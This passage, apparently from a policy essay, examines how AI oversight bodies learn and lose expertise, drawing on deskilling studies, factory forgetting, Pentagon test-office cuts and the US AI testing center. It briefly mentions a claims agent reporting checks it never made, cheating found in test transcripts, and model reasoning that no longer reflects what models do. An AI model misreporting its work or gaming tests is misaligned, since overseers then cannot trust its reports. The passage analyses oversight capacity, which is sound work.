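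Rotation moves people before they become too close to one company. American law makes the lead partner on a public company's financial audit step down after five years. The replacement has to learn the client afresh, which is the usual objection to rotation, but this may slow learning less than it seems. Schildt and colleagues found that learning in alliances between companies first speeds up and then slows down, so a reviewer who has spent a long time with one developer may have little left to learn from it.

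Five years would be too long in AI, where a developer may release many models in that time. An agency might instead move its lead reviewer after two years, let her overlap with her successor for a few months, and choose the successor from a team that reviews a rival developer. That would weaken personal ties with the developer and bring in someone who can compare it with its rival. It would not change assumptions that everyone in the field shares, so each review team should also include someone from another field, such as a security specialist or a nurse who has used the system at work.

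## What changes when AI does part of the learning

A nurse who has used an AI system for a year may know things about it that its developer does not, such as which warnings her colleagues have started to ignore. The economist Nathan Rosenberg called this learning by using. Some properties of a complex product show up only after customers have used it for a long time. His main example was aircraft, because airlines learned how often an engine needed an overhaul by flying the planes. Firms that deploy AI learn about it mostly in this way, since they use the system every day and a regulator does not.

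A firm learns from daily use of AI only through the mistakes it notices. Suppose an insurer's AI agent settles 1,000 claims a day and gets 20 of them wrong. Five customers complain that the agent paid them too little, and nobody complains about being paid too much. Staff who count complaints will estimate an error rate of 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 2 percent. To find the true rate, staff have to rework a sample of claims by hand, so the insurer must still employ people who know how to settle them.

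Firms also used to learn a good deal by getting a system to work. To use older machine learning, a bank had to collect examples, label them and train a model, so some of its staff learned what data the model had been trained on and where it was weak. Generative AI comes already trained. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 71 percent of financial firms were at least piloting generative AI, nearly as many as the 75 percent using older methods. But 65 percent of the firms that answered a question about bias did not monitor their models for it, and 55 percent found it hard to measure what AI was worth to them, including 76 percent of large institutions. Many firms evidently use AI without finding out much about how well it works.

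### Pedota's revision of the theory

Cohen and Levinthal based their theory on how people learn by linking new facts to ones already in memory. Pedota argues in *Minds and machines* (2026) that later researchers continued to assume, usually without saying so, that only humans learn, and that this assumption no longer holds. A neural network can find statistical patterns in data without a background in the subject. A variety of sources that would overload a person may improve a model.

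Pedota first mapped the published research on AI and knowledge in firms to find gaps. He then held 40 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with managers and technical staff at eight Italian firms that treat AI as a core asset. From these he proposed four additions to absorptive capacity. The first is "data heritage", the data a firm has accumulated, which affects what its AI can learn next even in unrelated fields. The second is the effort of acquiring and managing data, which competes for money with the ordinary search for knowledge.

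The other two additions concern how knowledge moves around a firm. "Virtualization of tacit knowledge" means taking know-how that people struggle to put into words and storing it as numbers inside a model, so that colleagues can use it even after the expert leaves. "Cognitive duality" is the ability to combine knowledge of a subject with knowledge of AI, usually because specialists in each work closely together. One interviewee, a head of innovation, said that in ten years he had never met a deep learning expert who understood a specific business problem well enough to produce a disruptive innovation. He added that people who knew their own field perfectly often couldn't explain what they needed from an AI.

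Cognitive duality is the most useful of the four for an overseer. An insurance inspector and a machine learning specialist who work on the same cases can each catch AI errors the other would miss. This fits the older theory quite well, since Cohen and Levinthal argued that colleagues should share some but not all of their knowledge.

The claim about tacit knowledge has less support. Pedota's interviewees believed that their models captured expertise, but nobody tested whether a model kept what an expert knew. All eight firms also sell AI. Pedota counts this as an advantage because it gives the interviewees two perspectives, but it also gives them a reason to think well of the product. All the firms had fewer than 250 employees, and Pedota accepts that the findings may not apply to very large firms or other countries. If an agency trained a model on a retiring inspector's decisions, the model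 might decide similar cases as she would have, but it might not contain her reasons for distrusting a certain kind of evidence. Her successors would need those reasons when the products changed.

If AI can find patterns in a field without prior knowledge of it, as Pedota argues, an agency that started late could perhaps use AI to catch up and avoid lockout. Pedota expects gaps to widen instead, because firms that start early accumulate more data and get better at using it. Much of this advantage depends on an organization training models on its own data, and the Cambridge Centre found that 65 percent of regulators use AI workflows built on outside companies' models. Latecomers can use such models too, but they still have to recognize which of the findings matter.

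### How AI could speed overseers up

Some financial supervisors report that AI saves them a lot of time. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, uses a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond issuers' documents. The tool cut the time for each analysis from four hours to ten minutes, according to an S&P Global article on AI in financial supervision by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues. At a central bank they interviewed, an AI agent cut a risk review from a week to less than a day and raised issues that manual checks might have missed. One of the article's contributors is a company that works on supervisory technology, and the article gives no error rate for either example.

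Checking the tool's work reduces the time saved, but the saving is still large. An analyst with 40 hours a week could read 10 bond documents in full at four hours each, or get through 240 with the tool at ten minutes each. If she also reads one in ten in full, the average rises to 34 minutes and she gets through about 70, seven times as many as without the tool. She would still read about seven a week in full, which may be enough to keep her familiar with what such documents contain.

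AI can also write and run tests. In the earlier example of a claims agent that reported checks it had not made, a colleague needed 59 runs to be fairly sure of seeing the fault. An AI system could do those runs overnight and vary the timing, wording and batch length to help show what triggers the fault. AI can also find anomalies. For example, an AI tool has already found cheating in old transcripts held by the US government's testing institute.

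Medical trials show better where this kind of help works, because they measure whether people with AI reach the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, mammogram readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their workload fell by 44 percent. But in the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, there was no clear difference between physicians with access to GPT-4, who scored 76 percent, and those without it, who scored 74 percent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

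GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a stronger model would not necessarily have helped those physicians more, since they already had access to better answers than their own. Some of an overseer's work, such as searching a thousand filings for a missing disclosure, is like reading mammograms. Other work, such as deciding whether a developer's evidence supports its safety claim, is more like diagnosis. AI will probably speed up document searches sooner than decisions about safety claims.

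Prior knowledge seems to help with using AI, too. In a summary of their research for the Cambridge Centre, World Bank staff report that many employees at financial authorities in developing economies now use chatbots for drafting and summaries. The authorities with more advanced tools, such as ones that assess risks in supervisory documents, had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years.

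### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The opposite worry is that people who hand work to AI lose the knowledge they need to check it, or never acquire it. The best-known evidence of loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. Across 1,443 procedures performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of those done before the system arrived and 22.4 percent of those done after.

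That is a large drop, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Other changes over the same months, such as in the patients or the workload, could explain some of the drop. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

A newer trial did not find the same thing. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

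| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using the AI than before. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, so the trial is mildly disappointing for anyone who hopes AI will train people as well as help them.

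The Norwegian study is also inconclusive. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, again with no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty runs from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. A decline nearly as large as the Polish one is therefore just within the range, though it is not the most likely result.

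The evidence that AI can stop skills from forming is somewhat stronger, because it includes a randomized experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All then took a quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17 percent, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15.) The assistant group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

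The gap between programmers with and without the AI assistant was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Experience does not seem to have protected participants from learning less, since more than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's own summary describes them as mostly junior.

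Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
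| Asked a question or two at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. Still, those who had the assistant write everything finished only a few minutes faster than those who asked about concepts, and they scored far lower. The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to harm learning more, since a person can give an agent a whole task without thinking about what to ask. Unlike employees, however, the participants did not have months to return to the library and learn it properly.

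Two other recent studies point the same way but are less conclusive about cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last round, and people asked for help more when it cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records on an open website, where anyone could use AI, with their entry into supervised contests that ban it. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it in place of practice, though both groups could produce the same work on the website.

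An agency would have trouble telling from AI-assisted reports which of its inspectors are skilled. Two inspectors might submit equally good reports when only one of them could have found the errors in a bad one. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the data that companies collect on AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether anyone is gaining new ones. The paper does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and current evidence would not support that conclusion.

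Overseers still need unaided skill, even if it matters less for many other tasks because AI will nearly always be available. They have to judge AI systems, sometimes with help from a model made by the company they are judging. In the Cambridge survey, 48 percent of regulators used OpenAI's models. If such a model misses a weakness in its developer's safety report, the mistake will get through unless a person knows enough to catch it. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and one in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

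An agency can get much of the speed AI offers while limiting the loss of staff skill. It could ask inspectors to write down their own view of a case before they see the AI's, and have new recruits do their first few months of reviews mainly by hand. It could also give everyone an occasional case without AI and track the results. These measures take time, and managers will be tempted to drop them when the backlog grows.

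### From finding problems to acting on them

Backlogs are likely to grow, because AI has made finding problems much faster than dealing with them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws its AI has found. A critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

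Maintainers may have fixed more than that, because they can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and some of the reports were probably recent. Some flaws may not be worth fixing, but somebody has to read each report to find out. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes a similar problem inside financial firms, where AI now writes so much code that manual review is becoming less effective.

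Overseers have even more steps to get through than software maintainers do. In the claims agent example, an AI that noticed the fault at once and confirmed it overnight would save only about three of the 24 weeks. It could shorten some of the remaining steps, for example by drafting the legal analysis, but somebody with authority still has to take responsibility for the decision.

More findings can slow an agency down. If its officials can settle five cases a week and AI brings them fifty, they have to take time away from settling cases to choose the five that matter most. An agency that has let AI do its reading for several years might have few people left who can judge which cases matter. Recognizing the value of knowledge, the first part of absorptive capacity, therefore becomes more important as the supply of findings grows.

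### Financial regulators and the firms they supervise

Finance has some of the best figures on how far overseers lag behind the firms they oversee in using AI. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre surveyed 352 financial firms and 130 central banks and other regulators. Respondents placed their organization at one of five stages of AI adoption.

| Stage | Financial firms | Regulators |
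|---|---|---|
| Very limited or none | 3% | 8% |
| Exploring | 16% | 40% |
| Piloting | 41% | 33% |
| Scaling | 26% | 18% |
| Transforming | 14% | 2% |

The Centre calls the last two stages advanced, and 40 percent of firms were in them, compared with 20 percent of regulators. The mix of countries does not explain the difference. In advanced economies, 51 percent of firms and 33 percent of regulators were in these stages, compared with 32 and 10 percent in emerging and developing economies.

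However, nobody checked the answers, and people who had invested heavily in AI had reason to rate their progress generously. Taking part was voluntary, so organizations with an interest in AI were probably more likely to respond. The stages may also mean different things to the two groups, because a regulator has no competitors to outdo and may have good reasons not to let AI transform its work.

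More importantly, the survey measured use, and a regulator can understand a bank's AI without using much of its own. Other answers are better evidence of that understanding. Only 24 percent of regulators collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43 percent neither did so nor planned to within two years. Just 5 percent collected data on bias. In a separate survey of 148 supervisors, which Fernández and colleagues cite, 54 percent said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. These are also self-assessments, but people have less reason to exaggerate a weakness.

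Firms may also have learned something from using AI that regulators haven't. The Cambridge Centre calls it "collective forgetting" when an organization automates a process and then can no longer carry it out by hand. About 60 percent of traditional financial institutions counted this and the loss of human oversight among their main concerns, compared with 42 percent of regulators. A regulator that shared the concern could ask each bank to process one day's loan applications a year without AI and report how many it completed and how many it got wrong.

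## How oversight capacity is lost

Erosion is a decline in the knowledge an oversight body can use, and it can happen in three ways. Departure happens when people leave and take what they know with them. Disuse happens when staff stop practicing a skill and it fades. Obsolescence happens when AI systems change so much that what the staff know no longer helps. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

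### How each kind of erosion shows

Staff departures are the easiest loss to see, but headcount can understate the damage. If one of an agency's 40 testers leaves, and she was the only one who could test agents that browse the web, the agency loses 2.5 percent of its testers but all of its ability to test those agents. Lynne Parker, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, has warned of a shortage of AI talent in government because private laboratories pay much more, according to Lawfare.

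When a skill fades from disuse, the loss goes unnoticed until someone needs the skill. Long gaps between cases cause disuse, and handing the work to contractors or to AI can too. Suppose an inspector once learned to trace an AI agent's mistake through hundreds of steps but has not done it for two years. Her agency still lists her as its expert on incidents, and it will discover how much she has lost at the next incident, unless it gives her a practice case first.

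Obsolescence is the hardest kind of loss to notice from inside. Imagine a team that has tested chatbots for three years by checking their answers to a fixed set of questions. The staff have stayed, they practice every week, and they have become fast. But the vendor has turned its chatbot into an agent that sends emails and makes payments, and the team's questions cover very little of what could now go wrong. Its managers see reports arriving on time and results that agree with last year's. The team doesn't notice the problem because it doesn't know what the current products do.

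Remedies for the other two kinds of loss can make obsolescence worse. A bonus that keeps the chatbot testers in their jobs, or a refresher course in their method, would help preserve a method that no longer fits. Similarly, an agency that relied in November 2026 on what the Remote Labor Index had shown a year earlier would be using outdated information, even if its staff remembered every figure correctly.

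### How quickly factories forget

The best measurements of organizational forgetting come from factories, where the labor needed to make each unit roughly indicates what the organization knows. Economists had usually measured experience by cumulative output, the total units a factory had ever made. That total never falls, so it cannot reflect forgetting.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed for it in their study of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. Their measure of a yard's knowledge works like this:

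*K* (this month) = *λ* × *K* (last month) + *q*

*K* is the stock of knowledge from production, *q* is the month's output, and *λ* is the share of last month's knowledge that the yard keeps. If *λ* is 1, the yard forgets nothing and *K* equals cumulative output. A *λ* of about 0.75 fit the records best, which means a yard lost about a quarter of its knowledge every month. Without new production, about 3 percent would have remained after a year.

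In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard found a much slower loss of knowledge at Lockheed, which built the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Demand for airliners varies more than wartime demand for ships did, so Lockheed's production slowed and recovered, making forgetting easier to detect. Lockheed kept about 96 percent of its production knowledge from one month to the next, or about 61 percent over a year. Benkard also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next. That is closer to obsolescence than to forgetting, since the workers could still build the old version.

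An agency that paused its testing of AI models for six months would keep 18 percent of its working knowledge at the shipyards' rate, and would almost have to start again. At Lockheed's rate, it would keep 78 percent.

The lower figure for forgetting is probably nearer the truth, even for the shipyards. In 2007, Peter Thompson reanalyzed the Liberty ship records and estimated forgetting at roughly 4 to 6 percent a month. Studies of some factories have found no forgetting at all. Such results depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. *Learning assessment and depreciation in learning*, a dissertation that criticizes Argote and colleagues' way of modeling forgetting, points out that one common type of learning model, which uses the average for all units so far, finds a statistically significant learning effect even in random data. This doesn't refute the shipyard result, but it is a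 reason not to rely on any single estimate.

It is also unclear why the yards lost knowledge. Argote and colleagues looked for a link with worker turnover and could not establish one, which is a problem for the view that organizations lose knowledge mainly because people leave. The yards may have built most of their knowledge into tools, layouts and routines. Or the turnover figures may have been too crude to show a link, since they count the departure of a new welder the same as that of an experienced foreman.

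An agency that tests AI may have a few dozen specialists, where a shipyard had thousands of workers, and much less of the agency's work is standardized. Losing one specialist probably harms the agency more. The agency can write down more of what it does than a shipyard could, but a written procedure for testing last year's model may be of limited use.

### When some turnover helps

In 1991 James March published a simulation that complicates the case against staff departures. In it, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. An organization's 50 members are right about some of these facts, wrong about others, and have no opinion on the rest. The organization also has a "code" of official beliefs, like a manual.

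In each period, members adopt some of what is in the manual, and the organization revises the manual toward the majority view among members who are right about more of the facts than the manual is. Both the members and the manual improve at first, but they also become more alike. Once everyone believes what the manual contains, no member is right about more of the facts than the manual, so the organization has nobody left to learn from.

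This may be tolerable if reality stays the same. March then let the facts change. In one comparison, each fact had a 2 percent chance of changing each period. When no members were replaced, the manual became more accurate for a while and then steadily less so, because members had all learned the same beliefs and those beliefs went out of date. When March replaced about a tenth of the members each period with recruits whose beliefs were random, the manual stayed reasonably accurate.

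The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they were sometimes right when they disagreed with the manual. Most of what the veterans knew was already in it. This is a serious objection to treating every departure from an oversight body as a loss. The chatbot testers in the earlier example might learn more from one new colleague who asks why nobody tests payments than from keeping the team together for another year.

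Three of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for a real agency, however. The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, but developers are likely to make their best offers to the people with the most current knowledge. It assumes that the manual loses nothing when a veteran leaves, but in most organizations much of what people know is never written down. It also assumes that the organization can identify the members who are right more often than the manual, but an overseer with little feedback may dismiss a recruit's correct objection as inexperience.

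The recruits also have to bring different beliefs, which they may not do if they all come from one developer. March's result supports a steady flow of varied recruits into an organization that keeps most of its people, but it gives little reason for optimism about an agency that loses most of its staff at once and hires few replacements.

### The Pentagon's weapons testing office

The US Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether new weapons work properly before troops receive them. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), and made it independent of the services whose weapons it judges. It shows what happens when a testing body shrinks suddenly, though AI is not its main work.

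In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. Authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the original positions were filled, so fewer people left than the cut in positions suggests.

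The order also ended contractor support, within seven days according to Military Times (2026). The office may have lost more knowledge this way than through the cuts to its own staff. Greg Zacharias, its chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the cuts involved "maybe 250 testers who are the cream of the crop." One contractor, the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the office's central collection of test data. When its work stopped, the remaining staff lost access to the data for about two months.

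The number of weapons programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programs had completed their testing, the department had canceled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years, so the timing suggests that the cuts contributed.

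Even with a shorter list, the work per person seems to have grown. There were about 2.1 programs for each authorized civilian position before the order and 3.8 with 45 positions. The ratio is crude because it counts administrators and leaves out military staff. Better evidence comes from the officers who assess individual programs, who told GAO they had received more programs, programs in areas of warfare where they lacked expertise, or both. One of those areas was electronic warfare.

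Refilling positions does not necessarily restore the lost knowledge. The office's cyber program fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9, while land and expeditionary warfare fell from 19 to 4 and then rose only to 5. An officer who moves from aircraft to tanks still knows broadly what a good test looks like, but may not know which of a tank maker's assumptions to question. A new recruit to cyber testing fills a position immediately but needs time to learn what the previous person knew.

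The order also removed the senior civilian deputies. GAO found that these officials had kept the office running smoothly when administrations and directors changed, and had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programs. So the office lost some of its standing in the decisions it is supposed to inform. Officers without supervisory rank took on the deputies' roles in addition to their own, though the director is trying to make those roles more senior.

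The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated other work and that the services deserved more trust. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, and GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. Hegseth has also argued that accepting more risk in buying weapons can reduce the risk to troops who would otherwise wait for them. That trade-off is legitimate, but to judge it the department would need to estimate how much testing it was giving up. Senator Warren's office, a critic of the cuts, complained that the department had still not provided any analysis to justify them.

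GAO did not confirm any case in which troops received a weapon with a fault that the office had missed. Its evidence on expertise comes largely from interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a bigger office. But the staff were worried about shortfalls that go undocumented, so a year without a confirmed failure is weak evidence that the smaller office is working well.

By July 31, 2026, the department had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. Copies no doubt survive elsewhere, but they are harder to get. Old reports are one of the few ways for new officers to learn how their predecessors judged similar weapons, and for outsiders to check whether the office still examines weapons as closely as it used to.

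### The US center for testing AI

The American government's AI testing center has changed its name twice. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented this as a change toward innovation and science. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, 2026, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

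The changes of leader are more worrying than the new name, which need not cause any loss of knowledge. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center and dropped him within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, while a department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent agency, became acting director, and the center still had no permanent head in November.

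The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer also counts half of a two-year government loan, and puts the money available this year at about $15 million. The center has also lost staff, and by the end of September none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. If that continues, the center will lose people, as in March's model, but won't gain the recruits who replace them in the model.

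In June, officials directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. The center was to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal, links the pause to concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern has some merit because a detailed account of what a model can do might also help an attacker choose one.

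The pause was only partial. On July 23 the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on a Chinese model released only a week earlier. This is decent evidence that the center still had capable testers, though it is unknown how much of the work the British institute did. But in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November, ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

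When CAISI stops publishing its research, other oversight bodies immediately know less, though CAISI does not, and its unpublished reports can still inform officials. Republican Senator Budd argues in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that open findings help outside researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. CAISI may suffer more slowly, because outsiders cannot point out mistakes in methods they cannot see. This matters because CAISI has already found cheating in its own old test records.

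The center's knowledge may also fail to affect decisions, which is a separate and older problem. Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but says they had little influence on the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then to restore them. The center appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Senior officials and presidential advisers then decided what to do largely among themselves.

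This makes the center's newest arrangement hard to judge. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff were recently asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could tone down findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. The second view deserves serious consideration because the center has lacked influence more than anything else.

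The center's closeness to the White House would be easier to welcome if the center still published its findings. Suppose its testers find a serious weakness in a model that the White House wants companies to release. The president's advisers may hear about it sooner and act on it. But if they ignore it, the public will probably never find out, and the testers may describe the next weakness more gently. A permanent director and a regular public report would reduce that danger without moving the center further from the White House. Concern about political influence crosses party lines. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to give the center more money and protect its mission from political turnover.

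### Tests that stop telling models apart

An agency that keeps all its staff, practices every week and publishes everything can still lose knowledge if its tests become too easy. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 uses a scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. The table applies this rule to two invented tasks to help show how the loss happens.

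| Model's position on the scale | Chance of solving the easier task | Chance of solving the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 1% |
| 400 points higher | 91% | 9% |
| 800 points higher | 99% | 50% |
| 1,200 points higher | 99.9% | 91% |

Each row represents the same improvement in ability. On the easier task, the first improvement adds 41 percentage points and the last adds less than one. If testers gave the top two models 100 attempts each at this task, both would get a perfect score about a third of the time, and the testers couldn't tell them apart. The harder task separates those two well, but it would have been nearly useless for comparing the first two models, which mostly fail it. A test is most informative when models pass it about half the time, so testers need harder tests as models improve.

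Scores on real tests have risen through this range quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete the UK institute's expert-level hacking exercises. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

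By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulation, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10. The simulation was still informative then, but perhaps not for long. Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that succeeds only 80 percent of the time would complete all ten attempts about one time in nine.

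Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could get past active defenders, which is the most important question. The simulated network has none, and the test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, if given initial access. Two models could both complete the simulation every time even if only one of them could get past a competent security team, and an agency that kept reporting the score would miss that difference.

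Testers can keep a test useful for longer by including several levels of difficulty. Britain's AISI says it grades its narrower hacking tasks at four levels, so a model that finishes an easier level still has a harder one to attempt. Testers can also record how far a model gets. On ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks in 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, but points for earlier milestones gave it 32 percent and an older Chinese model, GLM-5.2, 24 percent. If only full control had counted, Kimi K3 would have scored zero and the testers would have learned much less about it.

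*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models on data only NIST provides. Developers cannot train a model on secret questions, so a high score is more likely to reflect real ability. But if models really are improving, a secret test becomes too easy as quickly as a public one, and outsiders may find it harder to notice.

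When testers replace a test, they can't directly compare the new scores with the old ones. They can address this by giving both tests to the same models for a while to learn how the scores correspond. The Kimi K3 assessment uses roughly this method to combine results from many tests into one scale. Kimi K3's position on that scale was less certain than other models' because the testers could use only ExploitBench to estimate it.

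Sources of information other than scores can also become less reliable over time. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what the models are doing.

An agency can check for the simplest form of obsolescence by keeping a list of its tests and marking those that the newest models nearly always pass or nearly always fail. If most are marked, it needs new tests. This check would not have helped the chatbot testers, whose questions may still have been hard enough but did not cover the product they needed to test. They could have asked someone who used that product every day, or a recruit in her first month, to list what it did that their tests didn't cover.

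## When learning keeps up and when it falls behind

An oversight body that loses some of its knowledge every year can still keep up with AI if it learns fast enough. An agency with more to learn may also learn more each year, so its knowledge doesn't have to grow in a straight line. Some writers assume that oversight can't keep up. *The Moral Check* (2026), for example, includes a chart in which AI capability grows exponentially while institutional oversight grows in a straight line. On that assumption overseers must fall behind, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any straight line.

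Economists have studied the same problem in farmers, firms and countries that adopt technology invented elsewhere. They have two simple models of it, which give different predictions for a learner that is far behind.

### Learning in proportion to the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, began by noting that better-educated American farmers adopted useful innovations earlier. They attributed this to those farmers' greater ability to judge what farm journals and seed companies told them. Their first model assumed that people use the best technology from a fixed number of years ago, and that this delay is shorter for the better educated. They were dissatisfied with the model, partly because the delay stayed the same however much people stood to gain from newer technology.

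Their second model makes learning proportional to the gap. A learner far behind has a lot to pick up and learns a lot in a year, while one that has nearly caught up learns little because little is left. Nelson and Phelps did not include forgetting. With erosion added, the model for an oversight body is:

d*K*/d*t* = *φ*(*F* − *K*) − *δK*

*K* is what the body knows, *F* is the frontier, and d*K*/d*t* is the yearly rate at which *K* changes. The learning rate *φ* (phi) is the share of the gap the body closes per year. At *φ* = 0.5, an average new finding takes two years to reach the body. The erosion rate *δ* (delta) is the share of its knowledge the body loses per year as people leave, skills fade or systems change. The frontier grows at a rate *λ* (lambda). These rates work like continuously compounded interest, so at *λ* = 0.25 the frontier grows by 28 percent in a year, and at *λ* = 1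 it grows to 2.7 times its size.

The body's share of the frontier, *K*/*F*, holds steady when *K* grows as fast as *F* does, which means that d*K*/d*t* equals *λK*. Putting this into the equation gives *φ*(*F* − *K*) = (*λ* + *δ*)*K*, and therefore:

*K*/*F* = *φ*/(*φ* + *λ* + *δ*)

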